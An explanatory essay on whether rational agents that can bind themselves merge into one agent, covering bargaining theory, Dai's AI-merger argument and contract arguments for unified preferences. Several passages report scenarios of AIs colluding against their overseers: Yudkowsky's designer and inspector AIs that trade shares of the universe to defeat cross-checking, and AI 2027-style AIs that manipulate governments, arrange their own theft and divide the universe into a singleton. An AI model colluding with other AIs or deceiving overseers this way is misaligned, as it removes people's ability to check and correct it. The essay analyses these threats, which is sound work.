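# Do Rational Agents Who Can Bind Themselves Become One Agent? Negotiation, Merger and the Idea of a Singleton

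## What it would mean for several agents to become one

In decision theory and game theory, an agent is anything that chooses among options based on its beliefs and goals, such as a person, a firm, a government or perhaps a computer program. Both theories normally treat the number of agents as fixed, but some writers have asked whether agents can change it by agreement. For example, two agents might share a stock of steel, with one wanting paperclips and the other staples. They can fight over the steel and waste much of it, or they can negotiate. If they negotiate and each can make promises that it cannot later break, they have reason to agree on one plan for the whole stock and carry it out exactly. To an observer, they would look like a single organisation making paperclips and staples in a fixed proportion, which raises the question of whether there are still two agents or one has replaced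 them.

The answer matters because the same reasoning might apply to any number of agents, however powerful. If rational agents who can bind themselves do merge, a world that begins with many centres of power could end with one. The argument over whether they do relies on a few concepts, most of which date from the 1940s and 1950s.

### What an agent wants

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry with empty hands is worth 10 to her, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0. The chance of rain is 60%. To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Taking the umbrella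 gives 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. An expected-utility maximizer picks the act with the highest expected utility, so she takes the umbrella.

The numbers represent more than a ranking. If they were changed to 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes would keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home would come out ahead, 4.4 to 4. The relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter, but the zero point and the unit do not, so she could double every number, or add seven to each, and make all the same choices. If Alice's utilities express only Alice's preferences and Bob's only Bob's, we therefore cannot tell whether a 10 for her equals a 10 for him. The encyclopedia compares this to asking whether an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving. Adding the paperclip agent's utility to the staple agent's requires weights that set a rate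 of exchange between the two scales, and the theory of individual choice does not supply them.

A lottery is an option whose result depends on chance. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950) gives the example of a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac. If the Buick is worth 6 to someone and the Cadillac 10, the toss is worth their average, 8. It cannot be worth more than 10, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. One of the main objections to merger rests on this fact.

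### What a deal is worth

Nash's paper also contains a small barter problem that shows what two agents stand to gain from each other. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash gives each object a utility for each man, and the value of a collection is the sum of its parts. If they never trade, Bill's things are worth 12 to Bill and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack. That pair of numbers is the disagreement point, what each gets if the talks fail. Some of the deals open to them, worked out from Nash's figures, look like this:

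| Deal | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 12 | 6 |
| Bill's book for Jack's pen | 20 | 9 |
| Book, whip, ball and bat for pen, toy and knife | 24 | 11 |
| The same, but Bill keeps the ball | 26 | 10 |
| The same, but Jack keeps the knife | 18 | 13 |

Swapping the book for the pen helps both men, yet they would be foolish to stop there, because the larger exchange in the next row helps both of them further. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. The book-for-pen swap fails that test. Each of the last three deals passes it, and together with the other outcomes that pass they form the Pareto frontier. Note that Bill likes the fourth deal best of all those in the table and Jack likes the fifth. (That Bill's numbers are the larger ones means nothing, for the reason just given about Alice and Bob.)

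### What a binding promise adds

Nash assumed that two rational people who saw a good bargain would simply agree to it. They may have trouble carrying it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) makes the point with caps. Bill, dealing this time with Rose, has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide, once and without knowing what the other will do, whether to hand over the cap or keep it. Say that each values the cap already in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 2. The payoffs, Rose's first, are then:

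| | Bill gives | Bill keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rose keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bill does, Rose does better by keeping her cap. She gets 3 instead of 2 if he gives his, and 1 instead of 0 if he keeps it. The same is true for Bill, so both keep their caps and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by exchanging. Any game with payoffs in this order is a Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two suspects and a prosecutor. Game theorists call it non-cooperative because the players cannot make a binding agreement. If the game is played only once, neither player can punish the other later either.

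Suppose Rose could bind herself. An unconditional promise to hand over her cap would not help her, because Bill would keep his own cap, take hers and collect 3. She needs a conditional promise. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, show how such promises work with the example of a divorcing couple whose payoffs have the same structure. Each spouse may hire a lawyer, and everyone knows the lawyers' types. A tough lawyer is aggressive with everybody. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive with anyone else. Hiring the flexible lawyer never leaves a spouse worse off than any other choice would, and sometimes leaves the spouse better off. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a tough one, because the other side's lawyer would then be aggressive. In terms of caps, switching would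 lower that spouse's payoff by 1.

The condition in such a promise must be worded carefully. If Rose and Bill each promise to do whatever the other does, they could both give or both keep, and the promises don't determine which. If Rose promises to match Bill and Bill promises to do the opposite of Rose, no outcome satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment rather than on the resulting action, much as a contract binds one signatory because the other has signed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes how computer programs that can read each other's code could also make such promises.

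### Two problems, not one

Kalai and colleagues prove that when the players of any two-person game can make conditional commitments, they can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Such commitments can prevent cheating, but they don't determine which of these outcomes the players should choose. The steel users could commit to a plan that gives most of the steel to paperclips, most of it to staples, or anything in between, as long as both do better than they would in a fight.

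*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) drew this distinction for states negotiating treaties, and it carries over to other agents. Parties have a bargaining problem when they would all prefer any of several agreements to no agreement but rank those agreements differently, as Bill and Jack do. Parties have an enforcement problem when one of them could gain by breaking the agreement once it is made, as Rose could. Fearon objected that his colleagues asked which of the two problems a given issue involved, when nearly every attempt at cooperation between states involves both. States can write an arms treaty in many ways, for example, and once they have one, they have reasons to cheat on it.

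Nash proposed an answer to the bargaining half. He derived, from a few conditions that a reasonable solution must meet, that the parties should choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. For Bill and Jack that is the third deal in the table, with gains of 12 and 5 and a product of 60. The product is 56 if Bill keeps the ball and 42 if Jack keeps the knife. But Nash assumed that bargainers are equally skilled and know each other's preferences completely, whereas the states Fearon describes do not know how little the other side would accept. They bluff, and they hold out in the hope that the other will give way.

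Fearon also found that making an agreement easier to enforce can make it harder to reach. The longer states expect to deal with each other, the more they have to lose by cheating. But a longer future also makes good terms worth more, so each state has more reason to delay and press for them. An unbreakable promise looks like the limiting case, because it rules out cheating and fixes the terms for good. If Fearon's reasoning extends that far, agents who can bind themselves perfectly might haggle harder than agents who can't.

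### Four senses of "one"

Suppose the steel users get through all this and choose a plan that neither can depart from. Saying they have "become one" could still mean quite different things.

For several agents to become one could mean merely that they act on one joint policy, a single plan that specifies what each member does in every situation. This condition is easy to meet. Rose and Bill have a joint policy as soon as they have hired flexible lawyers, but nobody would conclude that they had become one person.

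More ambitiously, becoming one agent could mean that the pair has one consistent set of preferences, so that a stranger could predict its choices from a single ranking of outcomes without knowing there were two parties. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that contracts push groups towards this condition. A joint policy does not guarantee it, though. Two agents who both want an indivisible prize may insist on tossing a coin for it rather than give it to either one outright, but no expected-utility maximizer would prefer the toss to both certain outcomes.

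A physical successor might instead replace the members. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) imagined two AIs that build a third, transfer all their information and assets to it, and have it pursue a weighted average of their two utility functions, leaving the originals in control of nothing. Dai noted that minds unable to combine in this way might each rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal. Agents could therefore share a goal while remaining separate machines. Building a single machine also does not guarantee consistent preferences, since its builders could program the coin toss into it.

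In the most demanding sense, several agents become one when they form a single subject with its own beliefs and aims, as a person has. Facts about how a union of agents is engineered may not settle whether it is such a subject. A company, for example, has one board and one set of accounts, but philosophers disagree about whether it believes anything.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton can take many forms, and it may contain a great variety of independent agents who pursue their own goals.

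There are four main views about where agents like the steel users end up. The first, which Dai put forward in July 2008, is that they will merge, because a successor with one agreed goal spares them the continuing burden of trading with each other. The second, which Dai reached less than two months later in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), is that they may well merge, but the result need not be an expected-utility maximizer. The third is that they will stay separate and trade. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) contrasts a lasting world of this kind, with many AIs of roughly equal power, with rule by a singleton. The fourth and gloomiest view is that they may never reach an agreement worth having, because agents who judge everything by its expected consequences can bring on disaster by committing themselves too soon, as Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The "Commitment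 Races" problem*.

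## The case that agents who can commit will merge

The case for merger began as a comparison with business. In July 2008, Dai asked readers of SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, to consider two corporations that could gain by working together. They could stay separate and trade, or merge, and either choice would have overheads. He then asked how those overheads would change if the parties were AIs.

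### Two kinds of overhead

Companies that trade have to bargain over terms and enforce the contracts they sign. They also miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Suppose a steelmaker could profitably deliver at 40 a tonne and a carmaker would pay up to 60. Any price in between would benefit both, but neither knows the other's limit, so the steelmaker may hold out for 65 and lose the sale. These problems recur with every new contract.

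A merger removes some of the costs of trading, since a company that makes its own steel doesn't have to bargain with a supplier over it. But it adds agency costs, which arise when people act on behalf of others whose interests they only partly share. The shareholders of the merged company want profit, while the manager of its steel division may want a larger division. The shareholders can pay for auditors and bonuses to keep the manager in line, or they can accept the waste. Either way, they bear these costs for as long as the company employs managers. Companies therefore merge when they expect the agency costs to be lower than the costs of trading, and otherwise stay separate.

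Dai claimed that AIs would face the same choice with different trade-offs. A jointly built successor would have no private aims to supervise, and the original AIs would need to check it only once, during construction. Trading, however, would waste the same amount of value every year. If it wastes 2 units a year and building and checking a successor uses up 30, the AIs should trade over ten years, but over a hundred they would save 170 units by merging. Agents that expect to last a very long time should accept almost any one-time loss to end a recurring one. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, although he thought the process might stop just short of that for some other kinds of mind.

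Two steps in this argument are less secure than the arithmetic. Dai thought that checking a machine under construction would be much easier than checking what code an existing AI runs. That is plausible, but he offered it only as an impression. He also assumed that agency costs would not reappear inside the successor. A successor that controls everything two large agents used to control will probably run on many machines, some of which will have to make decisions on the spot. If they all run copies of one program with one goal, they have no motive to cheat one another, unlike a company's employees. But if the copies can diverge, the successor will need auditors, as a company does.

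### Why one plan beats a series of bargains

Even agents with no overheads at all would do badly if they bargained over one thing at a time. Imagine two prizes. The first is worth 10 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and the second is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob. There are four ways to hand them out:

| Who gets what | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice takes both | 12 | 0 |
| Each takes the prize they value more | 10 | 10 |
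| Each takes the prize they value less | 2 | 2 |
| Bob takes both | 0 | 12 |

If Alice and Bob settle each prize by a separate fair coin toss, they can each expect 6. If they treat the prizes as a package, Alice can take the first and Bob the second, and they each get 10.

If they toss the coins first and trade afterwards, they recover only half of the loss. If each has won the wrong prize, they will swap. But if Alice has won both, Bob has nothing to offer her, so she keeps them. With swapping, the four results are worth 12, 10, 10 and 0 to Alice, an average of 8. To get from 8 to 10, they must agree before anyone knows how the coins will land.

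The agreement must also bind them. If the second prize comes a year after the first, Bob has to stand aside this year in return for Alice's promise to do the same next year. But she could then gain 2 by taking his prize, which puts her in the same position as Rose with her cap.

Alice and Bob can do all this without merging. A long contract that gives every prize to whoever values it more would bring them 10 each and leave them separate people. The package deal is therefore an argument for commitment. An argument for merger would also have to show that merging saves something a contract does not.

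The main possible advantage of merger over a contract is that it removes the need for monitoring. Under a contract, Alice still holds her own resources and still wants Bob's prize, so Bob has to keep watching her. A successor that wants what the two of them agreed on doesn't need watching. Merger may also reduce the work of drafting. A contract that lists prizes one by one will eventually omit one that nobody foresaw, and the parties will have to bargain again, whereas a successor can apply its goal to the new prize directly.

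How much agents save by merging depends on how well they can bind themselves. If they could make perfectly binding commitments that covered every situation in advance, without using any resources, a contract would do everything a successor could do. If they could not make reliable promises at all, they could not trust each other to hand over their resources to a successor either. Dai's argument is most persuasive between these extremes, where agents can make promises reliable but must keep spending resources to do so.

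### Why the common goal is a weighted sum

Dai proposed a weighted average of the members' utilities without deriving it. There is a geometrical reason to expect one.

Each joint policy is a point on a graph with Alice's expected utility, *U*, along the bottom and Bob's, *V*, up the side. Alice and Bob can also choose between policies by lottery. If they adopt one policy with probability *p* and another with probability 1 − *p*, Alice's expected utility is *p* times what the first gives her plus 1 − *p* times what the second gives her, and the same holds for Bob. As *p* runs from 0 to 1, the result moves along the straight line between the two points. The set of points they can reach is therefore convex, meaning that if it contains two points, it contains every point on the line between them.

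No point that Alice and Bob can reach lies above and to the right of a given Pareto-optimal point, because it would be better for both. The region above and to the right is convex, as is the set of attainable points, and a straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap. (With three members the line becomes a plane, and with more members its higher-dimensional equivalent.) This line passes through the Pareto-optimal point and slopes downwards or, in extreme cases, is horizontal or vertical. Its equation is *aU* + *bV* = *c*, where *a* and *b* are non-negative and not both zero. Every attainable point lies on the line or on the side where *aU* + *bV* is smaller, so no policy produces a larger value of *aU* + *bV* than the Pareto-optimal point does.

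Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights *a* and *b*. The package deal, for example, scores 10*a* + 10*b*, against 12*a* if Alice takes both prizes and 12*b* if Bob does. It scores highest as long as neither weight is more than five times the other.

Weights have a more visible effect on things that agents can divide. Suppose Alice and Bob share one unit of steel. Alice gets a fraction *x*, which is worth √*x* to her, and Bob gets the rest, which is worth √(1 − *x*) to him, so each extra piece is worth less to its owner than the one before. They want to maximize the weighted sum *a*√*x* + *b*√(1 − *x*). At the best division, moving a sliver of steel from one to the other leaves the sum unchanged, so *a*/√*x* = *b*/√(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²). Equal weights give each of them half the steel and a utility of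 about 0.71. Weights of 2 to 1 in Alice's favour give her four fifths of the steel, with utilities of about 0.89 for her and 0.45 for Bob.

The same example shows why the weights should stay fixed from one decision to the next. Suppose one unit of steel arrives on Monday and another on Tuesday. Alice bargains harder on Monday and takes four fifths, and Bob does the same on Tuesday. Over the two days, each has a total utility of 0.89 + 0.45, or 1.34. If they had split the steel equally on both days, each would have had 1.41. Each bargain was Pareto-optimal on its own, but the two together were wasteful because they used different rates of exchange between Alice's utility and Bob's. Any group whose rate of exchange depends on who is bargaining harder at the time will miss gains like this.

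A successor with fixed weights avoids the problem, and once the members have set the weights, it can decide each situation as it comes up, without a plan made in advance. The expected value of the weighted sum is an average over all the situations that might arise. As long as what happens in one situation does not affect what the members get in another, the policy with the highest average is the one that picks the option with the highest weighted sum in each.

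The geometry doesn't determine which weights they should choose. If they follow Nash's rule and neither can get anything without a deal, they split one unit of steel equally and their weights are equal. If Alice could secure a utility of 0.6 by fighting while Bob got nothing, the rule gives her about 76% of the steel, with weights of roughly 1.8 to 1. Under that rule, the weights in the successor's utility function reflect how strong each party was when they merged.

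The derivation also has a gap. It proves that a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum, but other policies may maximize the same sum equally well. Where the frontier is flat, as in the coin toss for an indivisible prize, an agent that cares only about the sum has no reason to choose the policy the members agreed on.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi had arrived at the weighted sum by another route in 1955, and people who discuss merger often appeal to his theorem. He assumed that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, has preferences over lotteries that obey the axioms of expected-utility theory. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant.

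The theorem follows from the connecting condition, which makes the group's utility for a lottery depend only on the members' utilities for it. Each of these utilities is an average over the lottery's outcomes, and only a linear dependence preserves averages. The condition still allows a member's weight to be negative, in which case the group would count that member's gain as a loss. A stronger condition rules this out by requiring the group to prefer one lottery to another whenever some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent.

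Harsanyi reaches the same formula as the argument about the frontier, but from different premises. He assumed that the group is an expected-utility maximizer. That was reasonable for his purpose, which was to work out how a society should rank policies if it ranks them rationally. But here the question is whether bargaining agents become an expected-utility maximizer, so we can't assume that they do. In Harsanyi's theorem, Alice and Bob also don't bargain, and they have no disagreement point and no reason to join the group.

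The frontier argument starts from bargainers who have such reasons, and it does not assume that the pair has any preferences. But its conclusion is weaker than Harsanyi's. His weights apply to every choice the group could ever face, while the frontier argument supplies weights only for the set of policies being negotiated. If Alice and Bob divide the steel equally this year and divide next year's steel four to one after Alice has grown stronger, each division maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, but the weights differ. To get a single set of weights for all time, Alice and Bob must choose one policy for everything at the start and be unable to reopen it. The case for merger therefore relies on their power to bind themselves both to stop Alice from taking Bob's prize and to give them one permanent goal instead of a series of temporary compromises.

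### Who has argued for it

The mechanism still needed a way for an AI to prove what code it runs. Tim Freeman, who also took part in the SL4 discussions, proposed that the AI could let another AI watch its replacement being built from scratch. Dai pointed out that two AIs could use the same technique to build a single replacement for both. He also came to think that cooperative game theory, in which players can make enforceable agreements, described the process better than his original idea of averaging utilities and beliefs, because a party has a reason to merge only if the bargain leaves it better off.

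A later contributor to the forum discussions reduced the case to five points. Any conflict consists of a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem. Bargaining is hard, and nobody has found a fair way to choose among Pareto-optimal outcomes, partly because it is difficult to tell a hard bargain from extortion. Enforcement should be easy for AIs, and most imaginable methods lead to the same set of outcomes. The simplest method to think about is a jointly built successor whose utility function is a weighted sum of the original ones. Finally, the parties should bargain over a lottery between sets of weights, to deal with flat parts of the Pareto frontier. This version is more modest than Dai's first message, since the contributor treats merger as a convenient picture of enforcement and admits that the bargaining problem is unsolved.

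When Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), he was less interested in proving that AIs would merge than in what would follow if they could. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots, as pensioners do in a foreign country, provided that the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that AIs able to combine their utility functions would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not rely on those laws for protection. He also thought that the ability to merge would be a competitive advantage, and that some safety measures would take this ability away. An AI that lets a person switch it off or change how it works could hardly merge with one that does not. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*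 (2025), he still listed AIs' ability to coordinate as a risk, because it could concentrate resources and power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, made a related claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022): "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". He was arguing against the idea that people could stay safe by setting AIs to check one another. He imagined an AI that designs microscopic machines and secretly wants staples, and a second AI that inspects the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer may not know what the inspector wants, but it can still commit to sharing half the universe with any inspector that lets the designs through. An inspector that can verify the commitment has a reason to accept. Yudkowsky also predicted that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one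 another and leave humanity out.

Yudkowsky's sentence uses the verb "behave", which makes it a claim about a joint policy, and it could be true even if no two AIs ever merged in Dai's sense. His designer and inspector act together against the people who employ them, but each keeps its own goal and expects its own half of the universe. Yudkowsky also offered a variant in which the designer hides in its plans the code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between the two. This is closer to a jointly useful successor, but he presented it as a simpler way to reach the same division, not as a merger of the parties.

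One ending of AI 2027, a later forecast in narrative form published in 2025, describes a merger almost identical to Dai's. An American AI and a Chinese AI pursue goals that their makers did not intend. Rather than fight, they persuade their governments to replace both of them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe that it will serve both countries, but it inherits a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. It has no rival, so it is a singleton.

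*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario, is a less clear case of merger. An American AI called Agent-4 arranges for Chinese hackers to steal it, then joins a Chinese AI called Deep-1 in something like a "corporate merger". Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two work as one interdependent organisation, so that neither can defect. But when they later negotiate with a third AI over the rest of the universe, the Chinese AI, by then renamed Deep-2, takes 50% of space and Agent-4 takes 25%, so the merger evidently never gave them a common goal. The three AIs build a Consensus-1 of their own, but its job is to enforce the division while each party pursues its own ends. Scenarios like these can't establish what AIs would do, but they show how easily the same name can be given to both a successor that replaces its makers and an enforcer that leaves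 them in place.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

Dai himself noticed that a weighted sum of utility functions assumes the members have utility functions, and he had previously argued against equating intelligence with the pursuit of a fixed objective. He answered that a mind might first deal with any aims that a utility function can't express, such as answering philosophical questions, and then treat what remained as something to maximize. If so, the argument applies only to agents that have finished working out what they want. An agent that merged sooner would have to write its best guess about what it wants into the successor and accept the result.

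The members must also be able to enforce the deal, especially the handover of resources. An AI that gives up its resources while its partner keeps some back stands to lose a great deal. *AI-2027 Response* accepts that the two AIs in the scenario would have an incentive to build a common successor, but expresses significant doubts about whether they could enforce and carry out the plan. Even the AIs in the 2026 scenario are not entirely confident that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1's goals.

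Merger also requires the agents to reach a deal. It leaves only one negotiation, but the bluffing and delay that Fearon found among states could be at their worst there, because nobody can reopen it.

The derivation of the weighted sum used a single set of probabilities. To handle disagreement, Dai proposed, in a parenthesis for "nit-picking decision theorists", that the successor average the members' beliefs as well as their utilities. But people who disagree about the chance of rain can both expect to gain by betting on it, and a successor with one averaged belief may see no reason to bet.

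Finally, merging must not destroy anything the members value. In the steel example, Alice cares only about steel, so she loses nothing when a successor replaces her. Suppose she and Bob could each reach a utility of 0.65 as separate traders, after subtracting losses from bargaining and monitoring, and 0.71 through a successor. If Alice also values continuing to exist, or running her own affairs, at more than 0.06, she will prefer to keep trading. A paperclip maximizer would presumably merge, because it values its own existence only as a means to more paperclips.

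## The case that contracts give a group one set of preferences

Agents may be able to end up with one set of preferences without building a successor. They could keep their own goals and resources but sign contracts that lead the group to choose as a single agent would. John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, has argued both sides of this question. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he asked what utility function the world's financial markets maximize, and concluded that they don't have one and are no worse off without it. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares later persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts, and Wentworth and David Lorell set out the revised argument in *Why Not Subagents?*.

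### A committee that nobody can exploit

The usual argument for utility functions relies on the threat of exploitation. Suppose a man prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. A trader could charge him a penny for each swap, and after three swaps he would have the fruit he started with and three pennies less. According to the argument, he can rule out such losses only by choosing as if he were maximizing some utility function.

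Wentworth noticed that an agent can avoid circular preferences without ranking everything. In *Why Subagents?* he imagined a committee of two that orders pizza, where either member can veto a change. One member wants pepperoni, whatever else is on the pizza, and the other wants mushrooms. They will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both. But they won't swap mushrooms alone for pepperoni alone, or pepperoni alone for mushrooms alone. Their preferences are incomplete, because they leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. If they were indifferent between the two toppings, they would swap back and forth for nothing.

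No utility function over toppings describes this committee. If pepperoni had a higher utility than mushrooms, the committee would give up mushrooms for pepperoni, but it refuses that swap. Still, nobody can exploit the committee, because each swap it accepts leaves every member at least as well off as before. No series of swaps can therefore bring it back to its original topping, but with less money.

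Wentworth also showed the converse, that any preferences over a finite set of options match those of some committee with vetoes, as long as they contain no cycles. He suggested that people might be better described as committees of this kind than as single maximizers, and so might markets, where nobody has to accept a trade that makes them worse off.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell changed the example so that the vetoes do some harm. John and David share a pizza, and their utilities are:

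| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Occasionally someone offers to exchange their pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, which would take him from 2 to 1, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, which would take him from 3 to 2. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they will never get from mushroom to pepperoni if the only route is through anchovy.

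They could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first move and David gives up his on the second. The pair would then rank all five toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Whether both gain depends on which offers come along. Suppose that over 50 evenings they are offered anchovy in place of mushroom 10 times and pepperoni in place of anchovy 40 times. David would gain 2 on each of the 10 evenings and lose 1 on each of the 40, a net loss of 20, so he would refuse to sign.

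Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making part of the contract random. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one quarter. The totals over the 50 evenings are:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 10 | 40 | 0 | 130 | 60 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 10 | 40 | 110 | 130 |
| Random contract (expected) | 0 | 40 | 10 | 140 | 70 |

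The random contract leaves the expected number of anchovy pizzas at 40 and replaces 10 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. Since both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, both gain in expectation.

However, one of them will regret the contract, because a single draw permanently settles whether David keeps his veto. If he keeps it, they eat anchovy every night and John ends up with 50 instead of the 60 he would have had without a contract. If David loses his veto, he ends up with 110 instead of 130. The loser would want to cancel the contract, so it works only if it binds them both.

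### Why contracting stops at a utility function

To generalize the example, Wentworth and Lorell call a group's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers one option to another and cannot rank some third option against either. John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom and cannot rank anchovy against either. No utility function fits such preferences, even if we count unranked options as ties. Anchovy would have to tie with both mushroom and pepperoni, so these would have to tie with each other, even though John and David prefer pepperoni.

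*Why Not Subagents?* argues in three steps. The first is that members of a group with strongly incomplete preferences can always find a contract like John and David's. Suppose removing both vetoes makes anchovy rarer, as it did above. The contract then removes John's veto for certain and David's with some probability. At a probability of 0, anchovy is more common than it was originally, and at 1 it is rarer. The amount of anchovy changes smoothly in between, so at some probability it matches the original amount, and the only change left is from mushroom to pepperoni. If removing both vetoes makes anchovy more common, the same reasoning works with their roles swapped.

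In either case, at least one party gives up its veto with certainty, which is enough to remove the strong incompleteness in the pizza example. If John gives up his veto and David keeps his, the pair prefers both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom but doesn't rank anchovy and pepperoni against each other. A utility function can assign those two the same value.

The second step is that any group without strongly incomplete preferences has a utility function. We can build it by putting options that the group leaves unranked against each other in the same class. For example, a group might prefer pepperoni to mushroom but leave mushroom and onion unranked. It must then rank pepperoni against onion, because otherwise onion would be unranked against both of the others and the preferences would be strongly incomplete. And it must prefer pepperoni to onion, because if it preferred onion to pepperoni,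 it would prefer onion to mushroom too, and those two are unranked. By the same reasoning, the group prefers everything in one class to everything in the class below, so we can number the classes from the bottom up and use the numbers as utilities.

The third step combines the first two. A group with strongly incomplete preferences has a reason to sign another contract, so contracting should continue until the group has a utility function and no reason to sign more. Wentworth and Lorell allow for one exception, in which the members fail to agree on which of the many possible contracts to sign.

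The utility function in the second step only ranks the options. It determines that the group will choose pepperoni over mushroom, but not what the group will do if offered a gamble between sausage and cheese. The group therefore need not maximize expected utility.

### Short sight and missed gains

Wentworth and Lorell offered their argument as a sketch and hoped that someone else would make it rigorous. They found it odd that John and David look far ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the next pizza when they trade. This would make sense if something else, such as a designer or natural selection, had set their preferences in advance, but it is harder to believe of two people who make their own contracts.

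If the members also looked ahead while trading, they might accept a mushroom pizza because the neighbourhood was full of vegetarians willing to give them sausage for it. The mushroom pizza's value as a step towards sausage would fall as the evening ran out, or if they learned that there were fewer vegetarians than they had thought. A ranking fixed at signing would soon be out of date, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest that members should perhaps commit to a policy instead. That would weaken their conclusion considerably, because a group can follow one policy without having a lasting ranking of pizzas.

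The argument also assumes John and David expect the same offers. If David expects many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than John does, there may be no probability that both find attractive. But Wentworth and Lorell think bets or insurance might help.

A reader objected that even the random contract misses sure gains. Suppose the contract removes David's veto with probability one third, and the pair has mushroom and is offered anchovy, then pepperoni. Two times out of three they will stop at anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to the mushroom they started with. Wentworth replied that he and Lorell weren't looking for the best contract and needed only to show that strongly incomplete preferences always leave room for some improvement, so a group with no room for improvement can't have them. This is a fair reply, but the obvious way to do better is to add a clause telling the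 pair to take both swaps whenever both are available. John and David could follow that plan without ever settling how they rank anchovy in general.

Another reader pointed out that some steps cannot be reversed. If John and David can reach a better outcome only by first passing through one in which John is dead, and no later trade can bring him back, there is no contract they can sign to get there. Wentworth accepted that the argument might fail when a trade it depends on has no chance of occurring.

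### A single chooser with gaps

The dispute mattered for a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to build AIs that have no preference between being shut down early and late, in the hope that they would not interfere with the off switch. If agents tend to fill the gaps in their preferences, these AIs would soon come to prefer one or the other.

Thornley replied that John and David get stuck only because their trading rule is to refuse any pizza that one of them likes less than the current one. A single person, Clara, might have the same gaps in her preferences. She prefers pepperoni to mushroom and can't rank anchovy against either. If she has mushroom and foresees an offer of anchovy followed by one of pepperoni, she can accept the anchovy in order to get the pepperoni. If she doesn't foresee the second offer, she may keep her mushroom, but then she never learns what she missed and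 has no reason to change her preferences.

Wentworth answered that the real difficulty is not knowing which trades will come up, which can trouble even someone who plans ahead. Thornley thought his rule could handle this too. Suppose that if Clara accepts anchovy, there is a 50% chance she will then be offered pepperoni, which she would take. Accepting anchovy then amounts to accepting a lottery between the two. If she can't rank this lottery against mushroom, she makes no mistake by her own standards whether she accepts or refuses.

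Sami Petersen, then a researcher in an AI safety training programme, turned this reply into theorems. He started from a rule in Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, which argues that a rational person's preferences need not be complete. Under this rule, Strong Maximality, you rule out every option you like less than another available option. You then rule out any option you consider exactly as good as one already ruled out, and choose freely from the rest.

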